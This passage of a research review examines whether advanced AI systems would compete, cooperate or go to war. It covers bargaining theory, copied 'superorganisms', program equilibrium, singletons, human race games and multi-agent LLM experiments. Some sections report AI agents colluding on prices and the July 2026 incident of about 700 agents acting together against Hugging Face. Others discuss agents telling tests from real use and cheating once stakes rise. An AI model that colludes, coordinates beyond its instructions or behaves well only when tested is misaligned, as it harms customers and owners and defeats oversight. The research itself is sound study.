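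Fearon finds a third explanation for war, that some stakes can't be divided, less convincing because rivals can usually compensate each other, link the dispute to other issues or take turns. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that they could also draw lots. A decisive lead might be close to indivisible, since whoever held it could take back anything they had conceded. But the loser of a draw could still attack before the winner gained that lead, so drawing lots also requires both sides to commit to accepting the result.

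### What human-level AI would change

AI systems could share secrets in ways that people can't. Hammond and colleagues note that an AI system could commit to erasing private information, whereas people can't forget on demand. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proves that agents that can make disclosure conditional can, under certain conditions, reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. In the example, A could reveal its weapon only to a negotiator bound to use the information to improve its offer. Disclosure is risky without such a guarantee. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a buyer who wants to inspect information before paying for it, and who then has no need to pay.

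More disclosure can also do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which one player is worse off when an informed AI can publicly prove what it knows than if the AI did not exist. The AI could prevent this loss by keeping a promise to stay silent, but once it has the information, it has an incentive to reveal it. Human-level AI might also make relative strength harder to judge, because governments would have no earlier wars between such systems to learn from.

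The effect on commitment is just as mixed. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI might make its promises and threats believable by changing its own goals in a way that others could partly observe. B could then make itself permanently want to give A the 55 it had promised. But Hammond and colleagues warn that the ability to make commitments also helps with extortion and brinkmanship. If A commits to taking at least 70 and B to taking at least 50, they will fight over the 100 even though both would have accepted less. Each has a reason to commit before it knows what the other has done. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists incompatible commitments and different ideas of fairness among the reasons why intelligence doesn't automatically bring cooperation.

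The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, studies ways to limit the damage when bargaining fails. One is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to bargaining strategies that makes every party better off whatever its original strategy was. For example, A and B could replace their war with a lottery that gives A a 60 per cent chance of the whole prize. Neither would lose bargaining power, and each would save 10. Both would need to be able to commit to accepting the result, and an earlier commitment to fight could rule out the lottery.

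Rapid copying makes the commitment problem worse because the balance of power could change several times while people negotiate one treaty. AI negotiators could work faster, but that wouldn't give the side gaining power any more reason to keep its word.

### Groups of copies with shared aims

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copies of the same upload might not need to bargain with each other. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related uploads whose members would sacrifice themselves for its aims. Some members might regard a copy as a continuation of themselves, and others might care more about a cause than about survival, as some soldiers do.

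Such a group could save an upload when it was most alert, copy it for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times. The group could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best copy and delete the rest. After testing the loyalty of one saved version, it could run any number of copies with the same motives and replace them before experience changed their values. Shulman expected these groups to outcompete uploads that wanted to survive, and he expected countries that banned such groups to fall behind countries that allowed them.

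Shulman imagined a first strike that would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attackers. A superorganism might accept such losses because it could replace its dead using captured resources. In the earlier example, if war cost A only 1 instead of 10, fighting would be worth 59 to A, and the range of acceptable deals would shrink from 20 points to 11. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* makes the more general point that a conflict people consider costly might not be costly by the AI systems' own standards.

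The same loyalty could help powers that distrust each other to keep a treaty. Each could contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run on open-source software that protected them from tampering. The inspectors could communicate only in short public messages, which would make it hard to send secrets home, but each could report a violation independently. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would erase what they had learned. A country could then admit them without fearing that its secrets would help an attacker, a fear that is a major obstacle to inspection between states today. Shulman thought that many superorganisms could join such arrangements and eventually form a singleton.

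That power could also end human control. A government could staff its army, police and offices with copies that never disobeyed, and assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman noted that the government could use these copies to enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or permanent totalitarianism. He therefore recommended selecting and training the earliest uploads for good character, before competition produced uploads with inhuman values.

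In a reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson defended property rights and contracts as a cheaper alternative. He argued that both species and human organisations share values strongly in small groups but much less in large ones, and that even shared values don't guarantee good coordination. A group that kept returning to one saved mind would also innovate less, because the copy that was best on average might be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson expected copies with the same training to cooperate somewhat more easily, but saw no reason for such groups to span the world.

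Some of Shulman's methods fit AI models better than they fit uploads, since developers already start many copies of a model from the same saved state. But copies of the same model may not share aims, because rival companies can give them opposite instructions. Hanson's objection about specialists is weaker if copies specialise through instructions that leave the underlying model unchanged, and stronger if each copy keeps learning as it works.

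### Programs that read each other

AI systems with different aims need some other reason to trust each other. Game theorists have studied one possibility, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, Player 1's first:

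| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the ordinary game, both players defect and get 0. Now let them submit programs. CliqueBot is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With two simpler programs for comparison, the payoffs are:

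| | CliqueBot | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **Always defect** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **Always cooperate** | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. This is a program equilibrium, an equilibrium in the choice of programs, and it makes mutual cooperation stable in a game played only once. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

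Matching text is fragile because one extra space makes two otherwise identical CliqueBots defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) notes that players could add a list of approved programs, but somebody would have to draw it up in advance. The paper proposes FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its logic proves only true statements.

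Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this isn't obvious, since each waits for proof about the other. The result follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. If a system of logic can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. If the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can establish this from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. Both programs find this proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

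Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that stop after a fixed length of proof. One defects unless it finds proof that the other program will cooperate, and another cooperates unless it finds proof that the other will defect. With long enough searches, two copies of the first cooperate, whereas two copies of the second defect, even though the second seems more generous. When the second program faces its copy, it is searching for a proof that it will itself defect, and finding one makes it defect. Löb's theorem then implies that it will find such a proof. Two owners could therefore publish all their code and still misjudge whether their programs would cooperate.

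Simulation also removes the need for programs to have matching text. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If that probability is 10 per cent, two such programs run a chain of simulations that ends after ten runs on average, and both cooperate. This can work when the other program is hard to interpret, if the player can run it.

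### Why neural networks don't yet qualify

An AI system built from a neural network is mostly a huge list of numbers, and nobody can yet use those numbers to prove that the system will keep a promise. A rival would also need to know that the network it inspected was the one in use and that the owner wouldn't retrain it afterwards. Handing over the network for inspection might give away the whole system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that even if the owner sincerely promised fair dealing, whether the promise was kept would depend on how the agent behaved during the negotiation.

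Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both defect. Testing a system doesn't solve this if the system can tell a test from a real negotiation.

Imperfect inspection can still support cooperation. In experiments with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation generally increased as the programs learned more about one another. Inspection must be more reliable when there is more to gain from cheating. If it exposes a disguised defector nine times in ten, then with the payoffs above, cheating yields 0.3 on average, less than the 2 from cooperating. If successful cheating yielded 30 instead of 3, the average yield would be 3, and inspection would no longer deter it. An agent could therefore behave well in ordinary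 trade for years and then cheat on a deal with much higher stakes.

AI systems could instead write short programs to act for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, models instructed to deceive wrote programs with feints, but the programs did not earn much more than their opponents. A short program could reliably release a payment when agreed conditions were met, but it would offer no assurance about an army or a laboratory it didn't control.

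### A singleton formed by agreement

Rivals that couldn't trust one another's promises might create a singleton to enforce them. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) adds that a singleton must be able to control major features of its territory, including taxation. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. Even a moral code could qualify if nearly everyone followed it, favoured others who did and could detect those who didn't.

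A singleton formed by treaty might leave most decisions to its members. Bostrom imagines an almost invisible AI that enforces a few background rules, such as a ban on attacks. Such an authority could stop arms races because no member could defy it, whereas an ordinary treaty can't stop them if a powerful member can leave.

If a singleton governed badly, however, there would be no better-run country to overtake it or take in its refugees. Surveillance and control of people's minds might also make its rule permanent. A treaty would have to limit the authority's power over its members while making it strong enough to restrain any of them. Members could transfer power in stages and keep the right to withdraw it, but using that right might leave the authority too weak to restrain them, and the authority might refuse to honour it.

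Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. The trend is only weak evidence that a singleton will form, since neither organisation could overrule the great powers.

### Cooperation and collusion

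Anything that helps AI systems trust one another can also help them act against people. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects cooperate by staying silent to protect each other from the police. Two AI systems would be in the same position if a company asked each to report the other's faults. Duclaux and colleagues use "collusion" to mean coordination that benefits the agents by their own preferences but defeats the purpose of the arrangement they are working under. They cite reports that some agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

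A buyer's agent and a seller's agent cooperate on their owners' behalf when they agree on a price that both owners would accept if they saw all the messages. If the agents secretly agree to give each other more computing time at their owners' expense, they are colluding against the owners. Loyalty to the owners isn't a sufficient test, because two sellers' agents that fix prices serve their owners but harm customers. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers should control how much agents can learn about each other. But an agent needs to know something about another agent to check its work, and that knowledge might also help the two collude.

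### When a multipolar world could be stable

Several independent powers might keep the peace without a singleton if defence were easier than attack. In the first example, if each side stood to lose 30 from war instead of 10, both would accept any division that gave A between 30 and 90. An advantage to striking first would make agreement harder. If war again took 10 from each side, but A would win 80 per cent of the time by striking first and B 60 per cent, A would need at least 70 to prefer peace to a surprise attack and B at least 50, so no division of 100 would satisfy both. It isn't clear whether human-level AI would help attackers or defenders more, since a system that finds weaknesses for a defender can also find them for an attacker. The balance could also change with each new version.

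Peace is easier to keep if no power grows much faster than the rest. In the example of preventive war, no offer can stop A from attacking if A's chance of winning next year will be below a third. If two powers start with equal AI workforces, and one doubles every three months while the other doubles every six, the first will be four times as large after a year. Trade and copying might keep the powers closer together. If they didn't, the powers would need an agreement to limit growth, and the one growing fastest would have the least reason to sign it.

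Promises also have to be believable. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that without enforceable commitments, rivals keep losing resources even when they avoid war. Powers that expect to deal with each other for a long time don't need to read each other's code. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that repeated dealings can support cooperation, as can linking several issues in one negotiation, which countries do at the World Trade Organization. But a power that expects to dominate soon has little to lose from ending the relationship. Inspecting a rival's current system also gives little assurance about its successors, unless the promise binds them too.

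Finally, the powers must have aims that allow compromise. Suppose A and B care so much about total control that each values a share of the prize by its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole. War is still worth 50 to A and 30 to B. A would need about 71 per cent of the prize to stay at peace, and B about 55 per cent, so no division would satisfy both, although a lottery for the whole prize could. Owners could try to build systems whose aims a moderate share would satisfy, but rivals would find such aims hard to verify, and competition might favour systems that always seek more.

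Even if all these conditions held, the AI powers would have a reason to include people in a deal only if their aims gave weight to human interests or people still had something to bargain with. Otherwise, the powers could divide land and energy among themselves and keep the peace for centuries while leaving people nothing.

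## Experiments and war games with human players

Theorists can work out which choices would give a developer the best payoff, but real people may misjudge risks, resent a rival's move or keep a promise against their own interest. Researchers have therefore paid people to play a simplified race, and have asked experts to act as governments and AI companies in role-play exercises known as war games. Researchers can count the decisions people make in a paid race, while war games give players more freedom but also give the person running them more influence over what happens.

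### A paid race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either a Safe move of 1 step or an Unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and ended with probability 0.2 after the fifth and each later round, giving an expected length of nine rounds. Players therefore never knew which round would be the last.

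If both players chose Safe in a round, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player ahead at the end won a much larger prize of 100 units, worth £2. Tied players got 50 units each.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round risked a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 per cent chance of a setback. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group of players, and the other rules were the same for every group.

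The table compares what two players could expect if they never changed their choice with what people did from the second round onwards:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices by real players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 64% |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 56% |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, two safe players could expect about £1.18 each and two unsafe players about 14p, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. The rules help explain why. Against a rival that is always safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even in the riskiest version, that move carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and it raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to 99.

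### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting any data, which prevents researchers from presenting a chance finding as a prediction. The results supported neither of the two main hypotheses. Players did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. Before the race, each player had also picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70, as a measure of their general appetite for risk. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

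The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing the first results. Players chose Unsafe more often in this version, but the difference was barely statistically significant. This group also played later than the others, and 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent version. In an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the maximum risk had no significant effect.

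The study's best-known findings, on rivals' moves and on falling behind, are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after their hypotheses had failed. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of about 0.61). For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move, that means a probability of about 65 per cent. In the type of statistical model that the researchers had registered in advance, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses significance.

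The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step further behind multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.3. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis omits the player's first-round choice. But the estimates suggest that players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again when they were further ahead. The effect of position is also hard to separate from habit, because players who choose Unsafe tend to get ahead.

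All these results are associations, because a rival's last move depends on everything both players did before it. The experiment also had no condition without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model that reproduces the general pattern, but they chose its strategies after seeing the data, so the model's fit adds little independent support.

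### Private risk and shared catastrophe

In this experiment, only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a reckless rival's setback could not harm a careful player. In most models of the development race, by contrast, a disaster harms the losers as well as the winner.

A player could even earn more by losing. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival chooses Unsafe in every round. A player who does the same ties and can expect about 7 units. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind, faces no risk and keeps nearly 17 units from the round payments.

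This difference could bias the results in either direction. Players bore all the harm from their own risks, so they had more reason to be careful than a developer whose risks fall partly on others. But if players had shared the danger, each would have gained from the other's caution and might have found ways to encourage it.

In earlier experiments on contests, players also competed without facing a shared disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han report that these players often took more risks when this improved their relative performance, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took more of the reward. The size of the effect depended on the rules, the players' gender and whether they had won or lost before. Few of these experiments resembled a technology race, although the economist Daniel Zizzo ran one on a repeated patent race in 2002.

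In collective-risk games, players face a shared loss rather than a race. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which each member of a six-person group received €40. Over ten rounds, the group had to pay €120 into a common fund, or its members risked losing whatever they had kept. Half the groups reached the target when the chance of that loss was 90 per cent, but almost none did when it was 50 or 10 per cent.

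Cooperation in the climate game therefore rose with the shared danger, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. In the paid race, raising the private danger from 60 to 90 per cent made no difference. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that sharing the risk explains the different results. In particular, nobody in the climate game could win a prize by letting the others pay. A race with a shared loss would test the central claim of the race models much more directly.

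### Intelligence Rising

War games include more of the real situation, such as spying, elections and treaties. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-play exercise that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams of two or three people usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In at least 10 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so.

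In each turn, a team devises two policy actions and divides its research capacity among projects. It can keep either decision secret. A chart shows which technologies lead to which others, ending in "radically transformative AI", the game's counterpart to human-level AI. Safety research is on the same chart and uses the same capacity, so a team that pursues it advances more slowly.

When a team deploys the final technology, the facilitator judges how safe it is, and a dice roll usually decides the outcome. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system causes a bad ending. If three teams each had an 80 per cent chance of success, for example, the chance of a good ending would be 51 per cent. This rule gives the game a hazard externality that the paid race lacked.

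The facilitators saw companies race in most games. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it until late in the game. Often, several teams reached the final technology in the same turn. In quite a few games, the side that was about to lose attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and they often broke the agreement.

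Some teams paused research before reaching the final technology, and those games often ended better. But once teams were ready to deploy it, none delayed because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players already knew about AI risk, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their decision.

### How far the rules produce the story

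The designers built some of these patterns into the game. They made companies outpace governments unless the governments acted early, and made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality. Facilitators could introduce an outside discovery, which may help explain why several teams finished together. After a treaty, a facilitator could secretly tell each team how easy cheating would be and ask whether it would comply or cheat, so even teams that might never have thought of cheating had to consider it.

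The end of the game also encourages recklessness, because players don't face the lasting consequences that real developers would. A team that cheats in the last turn faces no retaliation, and a team that delays deployment may never find out whether its system would have worked.

The refusal to delay is more informative because the facilitator openly offered a safe alternative. The way teams formed national blocs is also more informative. The players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company often sat together and planned as one team without being told to. However, most players came from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Their tendency to play China as careful about safety is evidence of what they expect from China, but only weak evidence of what China would do.

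Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same three people helped design the game, ran it and supplied the recollections behind the study. Written reports existed for only 17 of the 43 games, and the study gives few counts of how often each pattern occurred. The game is meant to make players more aware of catastrophic risk, so facilitators had a reason to run dramatic endings.

### Crisis exercises for officials

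RAND runs shorter exercises in which players advise the American president during an AI crisis. According to Girven, RAND's team held 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios in about a year. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of Two Moonshots, a scenario about a race. Players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has crossed what it considers the AGI threshold and asks for government support.

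Players who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. These differences support the theorists' view that the choice between racing and restraint depends on beliefs about what winning is worth. But players already held those beliefs before the exercise, so it can't show that changing someone's belief would change their advice.

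All the players were on the American side, and the script had already committed China to the race. No opposing player could therefore accept an American offer of restraint, reject it, or accept it and cheat. The players identified a practical problem that many models leave out. They had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement were true before deciding how to respond, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

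### Which predictions the games can test

The best-supported prediction is that developers respond to a rival's recklessness by becoming reckless themselves, as the copying strategies do in Han and colleagues' model. The paid race gives exploratory evidence of this, and the behaviour of companies in Intelligence Rising is consistent with it. Players in that game also attacked whoever was leading the race, which matches the fear that a losing state would rather fight than let its rival finish. These attacks show that informed people find such a move natural in the role, but not that a government would order one.

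Several other predictions remain untested with human players. The paid race always had two players, so it couldn't show whether more developers make a race more dangerous. Both players could see each other's moves and positions, so researchers couldn't compare openness with secrecy. The race also had no safety research that could catch up during a pause, which makes pacing worthwhile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Intelligence Rising included secrecy, pauses and inspection, but the facilitators didn't vary each one while holding the rest of the game fixed. Researchers could test each prediction in a paid race by changing a single rule, and Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns.

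None of these designs covers the period after human-level AI. The paid race ends when someone wins the prize. Intelligence Rising ends soon after the final technology arrives, and dice rolls determine what happens afterward. The number of competitors stays fixed, so no type of player can multiply and crowd out the rest.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four sessions of another RAND scenario, in which players acting as senior American officials respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The designers wrote the attack, so the sessions are evidence about how officials would respond to a crisis, not about how AI systems would compete or cooperate.

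People could still play the owners of an AI workforce. Each player might decide every month how much to spend on supervision as the workforce grew and rivals undercut their prices, which would test whether owners let supervision decline. But people would be poor substitutes for the AI workers, because a human player can't be copied a million times, return to an earlier state of mind or let a rival read the code behind a promise. Theorists expect those abilities to change the competition.

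## Experiments with groups of AI agents and observations of them in use

Researchers have put AI agents, sometimes hundreds of them, into games about shared resources, prices, elections and war. Most of these agents run on cheap or small language models that are less capable than the AI workers that theorists describe. Researchers can therefore learn more from these games about how rules and group size affect competition than about the goals human-level systems would have.

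### Using up a shared resource

In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, a group of agents shares a lake of fish, a pasture or a river. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules as follows. The shared resource holds up to 100 units, and in each round every agent privately decides how much to take. Whatever is left doubles, up to 100 units, but the resource collapses if it falls below 5. The game lasts at most 12 rounds. Five agents can take 10 units each in every round, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 grow to only 50, which is too few for each to take 15 again.

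*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in a 2024 study sustained a shared resource. Most failed because they couldn't reason about the long-term effects of taking too much. More capable agents would sustain the resource if poor reasoning were the only cause of failure.

Letting agents set their own rules can also help them survive. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could propose and vote on rules for their fishery, and the software enforced the result. When fish were abundant, all five agents survived 22.5 percentage points more often with this system, but the advantage disappeared when the fishery could not feed all five.

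AI systems have already damaged shared resources outside the laboratory. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that programs collecting training data overloaded some small code-hosting websites and took them offline. Nobody intended this, but each program's owner gained from collecting data quickly, while the harm fell on the websites.

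### Larger groups and later generations

Willis and colleagues tested whether cooperation would persist in much larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to devise strategies for three games and turn them into short computer programs. In half of the requests, they asked for a strategy that put the group first (a collective attitude), and in the other half, one that put the player first (a selfish attitude). The programs then played for 20 rounds. Each program received the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, but not their identities.

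In the resource game, each player takes either a single or a double share of the stock. If everyone always takes a single share, the stock recovers fully and each player earns 40 units over the game. If everyone takes a double share in the first round, each player earns 4 units and none of the stock is left.

The game's formula helps explain why larger groups are harder to sustain. Suppose one player always takes a double share and the others always take a single one. In a group of four, the greedy player earns only about 46 units instead of 40, because it depletes the stock it depends on. In a group of 64, it barely affects the stock and earns about 79.

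Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and an attitude for an AI assistant. In every generation, each user compared earnings with another user picked at random and was more likely to copy that user's choice if that user had earned more. The table gives averages from the end of 100 simulations, each lasting 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0 per cent, the lowest total earnings possible in the game, to 100 per cent, the highest.

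| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players' contributions are doubled and shared equally | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Players draw on a shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups probably do better because some of them, by chance, consist entirely of collective users. Members of these groups earn a lot, and other users copy them. If half of all users are collective, a random group of four has a one-in-16 chance of being entirely collective. For a group of 64, the chance is less than one in a quintillion.

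Hendrycks and others predict this kind of selection, but here it acts on users' choices rather than on the models' own aims. The selfish assistants did what their users asked. The simulation also leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, which would slow the spread of selfish assistants. The results depended on how strongly users favoured higher earnings, although larger groups remained at greater risk.

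An earlier experiment had a more hopeful result for one model. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had pairs of agents decide how much to give each other, and later generations learned from the most successful agents before them. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and then groups of GPT-4o agents. These agents knew something about their partners' past behaviour, whereas the programs in the newer study were anonymous. The difference between the two results therefore suggests that a large AI population would need some way to identify and exclude cheats, but it doesn't show that newer models cooperate less.

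### Agents that pass their tests alone

A developer can miss these problems by testing a system alone or in a small group. In the resource game, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64, even all-collective groups reached only 50 per cent of the possible welfare.

Selection can add to the problem. Suppose a model passes a developer's test of whether it gives good collective strategies to users who ask for them. If selfish users then earn more and others copy them, the population can exhaust its resources even though the model still passes the test. Willis and colleagues measured earnings, not harm to people, so they did not show that safety declines in this way. But an AI population would face the same difficulty if careless instructions were more profitable than careful ones.

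In 2025 Hammond and colleagues noted that developers still tested AI systems in isolation, and recommended testing groups of them for collusion, manipulation and the ability to override safeguards. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025), Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues describe a hypothetical conflict that tests of individual agents would miss. After an earthquake, agents for a charity, two governments and a transport company are all trying to deliver aid, but their clients disagree about who should get help first. The paper's argument rests mainly on research about human groups.

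METR reported that in July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages during an evaluation, and about 700 of them acted together against Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. AI agents have therefore already coordinated on a larger scale than in any of the experiments described here.

### Keeping prices high

Cooperation between sellers harms their customers. Before language models were widely used, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* reported that simpler learning algorithms could keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The algorithms punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. But such algorithms need long and costly training, so it was unclear whether businesses would use them.

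Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in charge of rival firms for 300 rounds. The agents had access to past prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they should cooperate or avoid price wars. They could not communicate with each other and were not told that the rival was a machine.

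Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92. These payoffs, calculated from the demand formula that Fish and colleagues used, make each round a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prices | Cheaper firm's profit | Other firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| One charges 1.65, the other 1.92 | 41 | 20 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |

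A firm that undercuts its rival gains 7 in that round. If the rival then cuts its own price and both firms charge 1.47, each earns about 12 less per round than when both charge 1.92. If the rival is sure to respond, even one round of price war would cost the firm more than it gained by undercutting.

The GPT-4 agents consistently charged more than the competitive price. Their prices were higher when their instructions stressed profit than when the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. The average price with the second instruction was 1.69. Fish and colleagues returned the agents to earlier rounds and replaced their notes with a warning about price wars. The agents then raised their prices slightly, by 0.039 on average, which is evidence that the warning affected their choices.

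In February 2026, after two years of progress in AI, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instruction that stressed profit. Prices were still above the competitive level, averaging 1.79 (22 per cent higher), and profits were a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

However, both agents in this experiment used the same model and instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one feature at a time in a market run by agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They told a patient agent to maximise profit over a long period and an impatient one to do so over a short period.

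| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and information made high prices harder to sustain, but a difference in ability did not. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers took longer than two to settle on a price but charged even more. With five sellers, the high prices almost disappeared. Competition among many different owners might therefore protect customers better than competition among a few owners who all use the same model. In the resource game, by contrast, adding players made cooperation harder to sustain and left everyone worse off.

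A third study, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the number of sellers matters less than how their owners set up the agents. It used a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. When agents saw the full record of both sellers' prices and chose a price every round, they kept prices high, and customers got 15 per cent of the total gains from trade. When agents saw a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, prices fell close to cost, and customers got 95 per cent.

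In further tests, hiding the rival's price or summarising the record each roughly halved the excess in prices. But hiding prices doesn't reliably protect customers. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could see its rival's prices with one that could not, the second agent learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. Prices stayed well above cost, and the second agent took 71 per cent of the profit. This was a single run, and so was each of their tests with more sellers. In those tests, three agents of one type kept undercutting each other, while four settled at the highest price allowed.

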